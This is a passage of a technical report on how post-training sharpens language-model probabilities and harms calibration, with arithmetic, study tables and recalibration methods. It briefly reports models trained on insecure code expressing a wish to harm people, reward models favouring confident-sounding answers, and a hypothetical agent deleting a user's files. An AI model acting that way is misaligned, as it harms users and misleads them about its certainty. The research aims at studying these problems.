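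Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for a model that favours the preferred answer more strongly than people do. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. The arithmetic above shows that the stronger preference can arise without any fault in training, since any $b$ below 1 produces it when two answers start out equally likely. Whether the tendency spreads to other kinds of question is an empirical matter.

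Limited data can push DPO even further toward certainty. If each pair of answers has only one label, every winner appears to be preferred unanimously. The loss on such a pair keeps falling however wide the gap between the two answers grows, even if 27% of labellers would have chosen the other answer.

### When the result is a posterior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum using Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, $\exp(r/b)$ is the strength of the evidence for each text, and the tuned model is the posterior. They show that the penalised objective equals a constant minus $b$ times the divergence between the current model and this posterior. Raising the objective therefore moves the model toward the posterior, a procedure statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through.

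Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty not only stabilises training but also defines the distribution the developer wants. They note that reinforcement learning without the penalty produces degenerate text, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, achieves results comparable to those of RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds by matching a distribution, not by maximising reward.

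The optimum is always a posterior, at least when the reward has an upper limit, because $\exp(r/b)$ can then be rescaled to a maximum of 1 and treated as the probability of some observation. But the posterior is informative only if someone could describe that observation. Korbak and colleagues give the clear example of a model that must never curse. The target is the prior conditioned on the absence of curses, so every text with a curse has zero probability and all the others keep their relative probabilities.

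Hubinger and colleagues point out that rewards in this correspondence act as log-probabilities, and they suggest setting the reward to the logarithm of an estimated probability. In the illustration, the rewards would be log 0.6 and log 0.4. At $b = 1$, multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 and 0.4 by 0.4 and renormalising gives A an optimal probability of 0.692. This is the fraction of the original model's correct answers that are A. It is a posterior about text, not the model's belief that A is right, which is 0.6.

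A reward of 1 or 0 at $b = 0.1$ has a much stronger effect. Learning that an answer was right multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, but the optimum multiplies them by 7.4, which is equivalent to about five independent observations. At $b = 0.02$ it is equivalent to about 25. A reader commenting on the post by Hubinger and colleagues suggests that practical penalties are too weak for ordinary updating, and that training may resemble updating on a dataset with 50 copies of each example, in which case the output would be a posterior based on evidence that nobody has observed.

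For single tokens the posterior has a double meaning. If $h$ is the text so far and $x$ a possible next token, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(x \mid h) = \pi_0(x \mid h)\,\frac{V(hx)}{V(h)}$$

where $V$ is the average of $\exp(r/b)$ over the ways in which the starting model would finish the text. Suppose two opening words are equally likely, and the starting model reaches a right answer 20% of the time after the first and 10% after the second. If the tuned model can learn which completed answers are right, then at $b = 0.1$ the first word has a probability of 0.667, and it stays near two thirds however small $b$ becomes. One can describe this as a forecast of how a text begins, given that it ends in a right answer, or as a choice of opening according to where it leads. The probabilities are the same under both descriptions.

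Commenters on the blog version questioned whether collapse is a fault. One argued that the best action is not random, so a developer should often want a policy with zero entropy, and a developer who wants variety should put it into the reward. Someone replied that the disagreement was about whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. The objection is reasonable for questions with one right answer, as with the biased coin in the last section. But Korbak and colleagues note that a full distribution also lets people measure the model's uncertainty, which they can no longer do with a policy that always answers A.

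### Fine-tuning as conditioning

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, describes a related view called "fine-tuning = conditioning". On this view, a pre-trained model has a distribution over hypotheses about a text's hidden context, such as what sort of author wrote it. Training the model to produce a particular answer raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it. In the possible-worlds formula from the last section, training changes the probability of each world $w$ but not the forecast within each world. Korbak and colleagues instead apply the update to whole texts, treating the reward as evidence.

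Conditioning of this kind can bring probabilities close to 1 without any reward. Suppose half of all writers always name the likelier of two answers, and the other half name it only 60% of the time. The correct forecast for the likelier answer is 0.80. If one writer then names the likelier answer in all ten demonstrations, the probability that this writer is of the first kind rises to 0.994 and the forecast to 0.998. Near certainty is now the correct forecast of what this writer will say, even though the writer may still be wrong 40% of the time.

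Marks and colleagues discuss experiments that fit this view. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The trained outputs were the same in both cases, but an explicit request makes the insecure code evidence of an author who follows instructions rather than one who is malicious or careless.

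Marks and colleagues nonetheless consider the view "somewhat too strong". If it were exactly true, a tuned model would still be a pure predictor, with a different idea of who is writing. They cite studies that found internal features specific to tuned models, often related to refusals, although these made up less than 1% of the features in one comparison. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of instructions for making anthrax, as a plain document outside any conversation. The model always changed the subject, whereas they would expect a pure predictor to continue the instructions at least sometimes. When predicting coin flips in a user's message, the model also favored the result the Assistant would prefer.

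The evidence is mixed on whether training can teach something that no prior hypothesis contained. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pre-training data, which suggests that tuning mostly brings out existing abilities. Conditioning describes this result well. It is a poor description of another study they cite, in which small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch.

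### Whether the optimum itself is collapsed

Hubinger and colleagues saw the narrow output of tuned models as a departure from the Bayesian limit and attributed it to the direction of the divergence that training minimises. Pre-training penalises a model for giving low probability to anything people write, so it spreads its probability widely. RLHF mainly penalises the model for writing things people would not approve of, and it can avoid that penalty by repeating a few approved answers.

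GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the limit itself is often narrow. They start from the same log-odds formula. If two answers start out equally likely and $b = 0.001$, a weight they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely. They also dispute that the direction of the divergence explains the narrowing. In their simulations, the direction determines the result when the model can represent only simple shapes, such as a single bell curve, but makes little difference when the model is flexible enough to match the target.

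In GX-Chen and colleagues' second case, two right answers earn the same reward, and the optimum preserves the ratio of their probabilities, whatever the value of $b$. An answer that was 15 times as likely as another before training is still 15 times as likely afterwards. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because they want every good answer to have a high probability. But training has not reduced the diversity among the right answers compared with the starting model.

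Ties in expected reward also require the model to identify which answers are right. In the illustration, every right answer earns 1, but the model's uncertainty gives A and B different expected rewards, and at $b = 0.1$ the ratio of their probabilities rises from 1.5 to 11. At the optimum, a checkable reward therefore preserves the spread among answers that the model can identify as right, but it reduces the spread that reflected the model's uncertainty, which makes the probabilities a less reliable measure of confidence.

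GX-Chen and colleagues tested the tied case by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2. Both numbers received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The experiment shows collapse but only partly supports their explanation. At the optimum, the two numbers would keep their starting ratio, so a run that settled on 2 did not reach the optimum, and the runs that gave only 1s may have favoured 1 more than the optimum would. When the researchers added a bonus that offset each right answer's starting advantage, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often, so reinforcement learning can preserve variety if the reward is designed to encourage it.

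The revised abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* claims that the objective causes collapse regardless of the algorithm. Later work disagrees about how much of the blame belongs to the objective:

- *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the starting model filtered for valid answers as the ideal result, and this filtered model would keep its variety. The trouble, on this account, is that a neural network may be unable to represent it. As $b$ shrinks, training then drives the network toward the valid policies it can represent, which put nearly all their probability on one answer. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.
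- *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) keeps the older explanation, that the usual direction of the divergence makes a model settle on one peak of its target.
- *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) locates the pressure in the maximisation of average reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes. Its remedy divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

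GX-Chen and colleagues and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* disagree mainly about whether language models are flexible enough to reach the optimum, and the 1-or-2 experiment does not settle this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves only that, with a KL penalty, every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. The paper calls this preventing mode collapse, which seems to contradict the other two papers, but B meets the same condition in the illustration at $b = 0.02$ with a probability of 0.00003.

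*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) offers a way to separate the explanations. It measures concentration by the chance that two independent samples agree. In the illustration, this chance is 0.52 before training and 0.85 at the optimum for $b = 0.1$. The gap between a trained model and human answers then has two parts, the gap between the trained model and the optimum and the gap between the optimum and the human distribution. More data and better training might close the first gap but not the second. Whether the optimum is narrower than human answers depends on the reward, the starting model and the people chosen for comparison.

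### Training that stops short

Developers usually end training before it reaches the optimum, and stopping early can act like a penalty. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly under idealised training. If it changes at a rate equal to the difference in reward, the log odds of A in the illustration rise by 0.2 per unit of training time. After 10 units they reach 2.405, which is also the optimum for $b = 0.1$, even though this training had no penalty.

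To support a similar conclusion, Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments with reward models in which explicit KL penalties gave no more true reward than stopping training at a chosen divergence. They add that PPO, a widely used training algorithm, already limits how far the policy moves at each step. A recipe without a KL penalty, such as the one for Olmo 3's reasoning model, therefore need not end in certainty. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies training with noisy rewards, where the penalty does change the outcome. In its equations, the total probability of wrong answers tends to 0 or 1 without a penalty, but settles in between with any positive penalty.

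In one RLHF experiment, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account does not yet explain why. It also gives little guidance on choosing $b$. Knowing a real model's nominal $b$ is not enough to recover its beliefs from its output, because the model may be far from the optimum that the formula describes.

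Supervised tuning can also sharpen probabilities when its data are selected outputs of the model itself. Hubinger and colleagues regard training on highly rated samples, as in OpenAI's FeedME method, as essentially equivalent to a reinforcement learning update. If the developer in the illustration samples answers, keeps the right ones and trains the model to imitate them perfectly, the probability of A rises from 0.600 to 0.692. With new samples each round, the probability reaches 0.771 after two rounds and 0.919 after five, slightly above the KL optimum for $b = 0.1$. Each round uses a strictly proper loss, and the resulting model accurately forecasts that round's training data, but the data become narrower every time.

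Repeated passes over a fixed set of demonstrations also push probabilities toward certainty, but for a different reason. If each prompt has only one demonstration, a model can keep lowering its training loss by moving that answer's probability toward 1, even when other demonstrators would have answered differently. InstructGPT's 16 passes over its demonstrations may have had this effect.

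## Calibration measured before and after post-training

The arithmetic in the last section predicts that reward will push probabilities toward certainty, but not how far it will push them in real models. To measure this effect, researchers usually give a base model and its post-trained version the same multiple-choice questions, then compare the probability each model assigns to its chosen letter with the share of questions it answers correctly.

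### The first measurements

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on question sets including MMLU, which contains exam questions in 57 subjects. The largest models were well calibrated as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with the addition of five answered examples to the prompt. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the largest model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got much worse. So even a base model's calibration depends on how the question is set out.

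In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model trained from these base models with RLHF. Its calibration looked very poor, but dividing its raw scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three separate evaluations. This correction is large enough to lower an option's probability from 0.97 to 0.68 when the other three options start at 0.01 each. Because temperature leaves the order of the options unchanged and a single setting worked for all three evaluations, RLHF seems to have exaggerated this model's differences in confidence without erasing them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not repair.

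The following year, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed worse calibration after post-training than before it. The report gave the higher error but did not examine how the spread of probabilities had changed, as *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) points out. Few developers have since published calibration results from both before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the later evidence therefore comes from models whose developers released both the base and the post-trained weights.

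Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured calibration separately at different stages of training. For pre-training they used Pythia, a family of open base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every size had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 when predicting the next token of ordinary text. On MMLU, all sizes did little better than guessing, but the larger ones had lower calibration error because they were less confident.

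Zhu and colleagues post-trained LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta. Their instruction data included Alpaca, a set of 52,000 requests and answers generated with an OpenAI model. They measured calibration on MMLU, on ordinary text and on the first token of names in Wikipedia articles. Instruction tuning made calibration worse on all three tasks, including the prediction of ordinary text. Synthetic training data increased the harm, while methods that train only a small number of parameters limited it. RLHF did little further harm, and Zhu and colleagues credit it with helping to maintain calibration.

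### Base and tuned models on the same questions

A chat model normally receives its input in a chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Earlier studies had tested tuned models only in this format, so the format itself might have caused the miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of the format from that of tuning. They gave MMLU questions to six base models and to their tuned versions, testing the tuned versions both with a plain prompt and in the chat template.

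| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat format | Error rate, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |
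| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.271 |

The tuned weights account for more than four fifths of the average rise in calibration error. The rest comes from the chat format, though perhaps not entirely, because the two prompts also differ slightly in wording. Although calibration worsened, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and by another 1.1 with the chat format.

The last column shows how extreme these figures are. A model that gave its chosen letter a probability of 1 on every question would have a calibration error equal to its error rate. Both Gemma models come very close to this, while the Llama models reach only about half of it. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say that their measure covers all four options, but the values fit a measure of the chosen option alone. If all four counted equally, an always-certain model with the error rate of Gemma 3 4B would score only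 0.21.)

Müller and colleagues found the same concentration in a larger set of models. They compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from several developers on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The hardest was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed so that looking things up doesn't help. Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter for almost every question, though Mistral's models were an exception. Calibration error was higher on GPQA and on arithmetic problems than on MMLU.

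Müller and colleagues call this concentration polarisation and distinguish it from overconfidence. A model whose confidence is always ten points too high is overconfident, but a user can still see which answers are doubtful. A polarised model states almost the same confidence for every answer. It can have a low ECE on easy questions, like the earlier model that always stated 0.70.

They also argue that adjusting the temperature cannot repair a polarised model, because once the gaps between raw scores are very large, the remaining differences are mostly noise. This would make the tuned models they studied worse than the one Kadavath and colleagues repaired in 2022, but they kept the temperature fixed throughout, so they did not test the claim. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 look alike on a plot, but their log odds are 6.9 and 11.5, and that difference could still separate safer answers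 from riskier ones. Testing this would require checking the log-probabilities against the right answers.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Kadavath and colleagues suspected that models might be overconfident about their own samples, but noted that a language model usually has no explicit way to distinguish its own text from someone else's. The chat format provides one by marking who wrote each message.

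To test whether this matters, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave each tuned model an MMLU question with one of its four options as a proposed answer. They placed the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked how likely it was to be correct. They repeated this for all four options and measured the model's confidence in three ways: by reading the probability of "true", by asking for a percentage, and by offering seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table gives averages over the six models.

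| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence when the answer is in the assistant's turn | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's turn | ECE, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.340 |

The researchers inserted every option in turn, so the models had not chosen these answers. The extra confidence therefore came from how the conversation presented the answer. Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect.

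Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right, as if it would answer only when confident. Similarly, a forecaster who knew only that the Assistant had answered C, and that it is right 75% of the time, could give C a probability of 75%. If the forecaster did this for each of four options in separate conversations, the probabilities would total 300%, although only one option can be right. In the experiment, the totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn. They also exceeded 100% when the answers were in the user's turn, ranging from 135% to 243%, so attributing the answers to the assistant explains only part of the overconfidence.

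The experiment does not isolate ownership perfectly, because the researchers wrote "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other when asking for a percentage or a phrase. This wording may have contributed to the gap. The effect also varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3 30B. In GPT-5.2 it was 8 to 22 points, depending on how the researchers asked, and it averaged 8 to 20 points on a version of MMLU without listed options. Confidence obtained by asking a model about its answer is therefore a separate measurement from the probability it gave that answer, and has its own biases.

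### Differences in wording and in meaning

A useful measure of confidence should not depend much on how the user words a question. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They drew 12 answers per question at a temperature of 0.6. In one condition all 12 answered the same wording, and in others the researchers split the 12 among up to six paraphrases. They measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning.

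Cox and colleagues measure how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, though they call the result calibration. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Adding ten points to every confidence value would leave the score unchanged but would worsen calibration in the usual sense.

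| Questions | Base, one wording | Chat, one wording | Base, six wordings | Chat, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 87.5% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| Natural Questions | 77.8% | 68.1% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model but closed about half the gap between it and the chat model. The chat model's answers also depended more on the wording. With two wordings of each TriviaQA question, differences between wordings made up 38% of the variation in the chat model's answers and 34% in the base model's. On Natural Questions, the figures were 32% and 26%. Cox and colleagues give 17% as the baseline for a model that ignores wording. Repeated answers to a single prompt can therefore understate how uncertain a chat model is about the underlying question.

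Even so, the information in the probabilities may have survived post-training. If a chat model answers two questions 12 times each and never varies its answer to either, the method assigns both the same uncertainty, even if the model gave one answer a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.9999. The log-probabilities might still rank the answers correctly, but many users see only the text and so lose that information.

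Grouping answers by meaning also solves a problem from earlier in this report, that a model can divide its probability among several wordings of one answer. If $c$ is a meaning, such as "the capital is Canberra", and $y$ is a complete answer to question $q$, then

$$P(c \mid q) = \sum_{y \text{ that means } c} P(y \mid q)$$

If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30 and longer sentences naming Canberra a total of 0.65, the probability that it answers Canberra in some form is 0.95. Nobody can list every possible sentence, so researchers estimate this sum by sampling answers and counting those that mean the same thing.

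In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) studied calibration over groups of answers with the same meaning. Müller and colleagues report that language models were strongly calibrated at this level, even where the token probabilities were not, but that the study tested only short answers that needed a single step. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, however, cite the same work among studies in which post-training degrades calibration. Grouping answers by meaning therefore removes the problem of wording, but it does not guarantee that a tuned model is as well calibrated as its base model.

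### Confidence after a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so the probability of the final token measures the model's confidence given those steps. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, choosing A in six runs and B in four, and gives its final letter a probability of 0.99 every time. Any single run would suggest 99% confidence, even though the model chooses A only 60% of the time.

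Both figures are correct, because they answer different questions. If $r$ is a chain of reasoning, the probability that the model ends with A is

$$P(A \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\; P(A \mid q, r)$$

If 60% of chains support A and 40% support B, and the model then gives the supported answer a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, A's total probability is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.598. The final token has a probability of 0.99 because the model only has to copy the answer the chain has already reached. Most of the uncertainty is about which chain the model writes. The chain plays the same role here as the hidden facts in the possible-worlds formula.

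The 60% is still only a frequency of answers. It would be a calibrated measure of belief if the majority answer were right on about 60% of the questions with a six-to-four split. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of that frequency. If the true share for A is 60%, ten runs will produce between four and eight As about 90% of the time.

Reasoning models vary in how completely they settle on one answer. In the tests by Müller and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral committed to one option early in the reasoning, and their final-letter probabilities were as polarised as those of ordinary instruction-tuned models. Qwen3's reasoning version and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 compared several options as they reasoned. Their final-letter probabilities kept some spread, and their calibration was close to that of the base models or better. This took much longer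 reasoning. In a separate test on GPQA, Qwen3's reasoning version averaged 6,827 tokens per response, against 2,838 for the smaller gpt-oss model.

Müller and colleagues think differences in training are the most plausible explanation, but say their data cannot establish this. The comparison has other weaknesses. The two DeepSeek models are distilled, meaning they learned to imitate another model's output, so their spread may come from imitation rather than from how R1 itself was trained. Magistral often failed to finish its reasoning. Its polarised probabilities come from responses that the researchers had to cut off and end with a sentence telling it to answer with one letter.

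In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues tested confidence across runs directly. They collected 685,000 long responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models, usually ten per prompt, and measured confidence as the share of responses that agreed. This was the best calibrated of the four measures they compared, and the only one they considered reliable. Asking the models for a percentage and reading the probability of "true" both produced high confidence that had little relation to accuracy, although the gpt-oss models' stated percentages were somewhat better than those of the other models.

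Agreement is a limited measure because a model that makes the same mistake in all ten runs gets a confidence of 100%. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each option separately, so "incorrect" was the right judgement three times out of four. Agreement on these judgements may be easier to calibrate than agreement on a single answer chosen from many. The experiment shows that agreement can be a useful measure after post-training. It does not show whether post-training made the measure worse, because it left out base models, which could not handle the long-form task. The results of Cox and colleagues suggest that post-training did make it worse for Llama 2.

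### Which stage of post-training does the damage

Researchers seem to attribute the effects of post-training to different stages, partly because they use different names for the same comparison. Müller and colleagues cite the GPT-4 technical report for the effect of instruction tuning, while Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for the effect of RLHF. Cox and colleagues attribute the behaviour of Llama 2's chat version to RLHF, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use "instruction-tuned" for any model that has been through post-training. Comparing a base model with a finished release shows the combined effect of every stage in between, so it cannot show which stage is responsible.

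Zhu and colleagues do separate the stages, and their results show that instruction tuning alone can harm calibration. As the last section suggested, this may be because repeated training on one answer per prompt rewards certainty even when other answers would have been acceptable. Their finding about synthetic data fits this explanation, since answers from a single model probably vary less than answers from many people.

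Their finding that RLHF adds little is harder to generalise. It comes from one 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023, and the effect of RLHF depends on the reward, the KL penalty and the length of training. A ceiling on calibration error may also have limited the effect. If instruction tuning has already made a model nearly certain on every question, as in the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, later training can hardly raise its calibration error unless its accuracy falls. A small additional effect would then be weak evidence of how RLHF affects a model that is less certain.

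Kadavath and colleagues provide some evidence that RLHF can harm calibration, since they attribute their model's poor calibration to reinforcement learning. However, they compared the model only before and after post-training, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct. This would push a policy towards sounding certain, in addition to the sharpening that any reward produces.

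The results are compatible if instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can both push probabilities toward certainty, by amounts that depend on the training recipe. The evidence that instruction tuning does this is stronger, because Zhu and colleagues measured its effect before RLHF began. The separate effect of reinforcement learning remains uncertain, especially for recent models that undergo much more of it. Mistral's exception and the differences among reasoning models also show that a stage's name doesn't reliably predict its effect. A better test would measure one model's calibration after every stage and repeat this with different data and rewards, which is possible with fully open families such as Olmo 3.

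### What multiple-choice tests cannot show

Multiple-choice questions are convenient because each answer is a single token that is either right or wrong. But they remove much of the uncertainty a model would face in ordinary use, because it only has to compare the options given, without having to think of the right answer or recognise that none of them is correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that models had trouble with "none of the above", which suggests that this difference matters, at least for the models they tested.

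The tests may also measure something other than the answer a user would see. Chat models often begin a reply with a word such as "Certainly", and Wang and colleagues (2024), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that first-token probabilities do not match the answers that instruction-tuned models give in their text. Müller and colleagues avoided invalid replies by forcing the models to produce one of the four letters, but the models might not have given the same replies without that constraint.

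Prompts can also favour one kind of model. With the prompt Müller and colleagues chose, instruction-tuned models put 99% of their probability on the four letters, while base models put 24% there. Another prompt raised the base models' share to 59% but lowered the instruction-tuned models' share to 36%. A comparison on one shared prompt can therefore mix the effect of training with the effect of the format. Müller and colleagues found that dividing the letters' probabilities by their sum improved calibration, because the raw numbers mostly reflected whether the model had followed the format.

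The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as answers get longer and stops being a useful measure of confidence. Müller and colleagues saw this in a method that multiplies a confidence value for each token. Their instruction-tuned models averaged 1,123 tokens per response on GPQA, and the method's scores fell almost to zero for right and wrong answers alike. Confidence can also be measured by counting how many sampled answers agree in meaning. This works for a number or a name, but it is much harder for an essay that makes twenty claims, some of them correct.

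Much open text, such as a short story, also has no right answer to check a probability against. A model with well-calibrated probabilities on MMLU could still write nearly the same story every time, and a model that writes varied stories could assign a probability near 1 to every MMLU answer it chooses.

As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, standard calibration measures also will not detect the very low-probability actions that models can take when acting as agents. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files in one run out of 10,000, although its probabilities implied it would never do so. Because the ECE weights each error by how often it occurs, this one would add only 0.0001 to the total.

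## Ways to get usable probabilities from a post-trained model

Usable probabilities can come from correcting a post-trained model's token probabilities, taking a number from its text, or training it further. Most of the methods below aim at the belief reading, in which the number should match how often the model's answers are right. A number that does this well may no longer show how a document would continue or how often the model would print the answer.

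### One temperature for every answer

Temperature scaling fits a single temperature, T, to questions with known answers, usually by minimising log loss, and then applies it to new questions. This divides all the log odds by T and preserves the ranking of each question's options, so accuracy doesn't change.

A single temperature is enough when post-training has exaggerated all the log odds by about the same factor, as seems to have happened in the RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues recalibrated. Suppose a model answering two-option questions is right 75% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 0.90, and 91% of the time when it gives 0.99. A temperature of 2 corrects both, turning 0.90 into 0.75 and 0.99 into 0.91.

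A single temperature fails when answers with the same probability need different corrections. Suppose a model gives every answer a probability of 0.99 on 100 history questions and 100 law questions, but gets 91% of the history questions and 60% of the law questions right. The history answers need a temperature of 2 and the law answers about 11. Using 4.1 for both turns every 0.99 into 0.755, the average accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) over all 200 questions is then close to zero, but the probabilities are about 15 points too low for history and 15 points too high for law.

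With more than two options, changing the temperature can also change which of two questions the model seems surer about. For example, suppose the option probabilities are 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 for the first question, while for the second the top option has 0.51 and the other three share the rest equally. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.44 and 0.37, so the model now seems surer about the first question.

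### A separate temperature for each token

In ordinary text, only a few tokens carry the answer, so a temperature fitted to whole replies depends mostly on grammar and connecting phrases. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that uses the model's internal state at each position to set a temperature for the next token. This method scales all the scores at a position by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order of the tokens there either.

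They train the added network on replies that GPT-4 wrote to general instructions. When the model's top token matches the next token in GPT-4's reply, the loss is ordinary log loss with weight $1-\alpha$. When it doesn't match, the loss pulls the probabilities toward an even spread over the whole vocabulary, with weight $\alpha$. If $p$ is the chance that the top token matches, and the network could produce any distribution, the loss would be lowest when the top token had a probability of about

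$$q = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,p}{(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,(1-p)}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used for the main results, $q$ equals $p$. At 0.6, a token with a 75% chance of matching would get only 0.67. Xie and colleagues found that 0.6 improved calibration on MMLU but began to harm it on TriviaQA. The corrected number is best read as the chance that the top token is right, judged against GPT-4's replies. It gives little information about the alternatives, because the loss pulls them toward equal probabilities regardless of what people would write.

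The table compares calibration error for some of the models and tests. The single temperature was fitted on the same general instruction data as the adaptive one, not on questions like those in the tests.

| Chat model and test | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, one temperature | ECE, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
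| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 7B, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |

Adaptive scaling helped a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others. For Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, using a single temperature gave an ECE almost as good as adaptive scaling did, and a better Brier score (0.185 against 0.200).

### Asking the model how sure it is

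In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five chat models for an answer and the probability that it was right. They concluded that this stated confidence was often better calibrated than the models' conditional probabilities. But many of the models did not provide token probabilities, so they estimated the conditional probabilities from agreement among ten sampled answers. Their result therefore doesn't show that stated confidence is better calibrated than log-probabilities. The table gives GPT-4's calibration error on trivia, on science exam questions (SciQ) and on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

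| Source of GPT-4's confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, best of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, helped most on the two harder tests. Tian and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people are less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Stated probabilities did not beat agreement among sampled answers for every model. On TriviaQA, with temperature scaling applied to both measures, agreement had the better (lower) Brier score for Llama 2 70B (0.156 against 0.186 for one stated guess) and Claude 1 (0.117 against 0.160).

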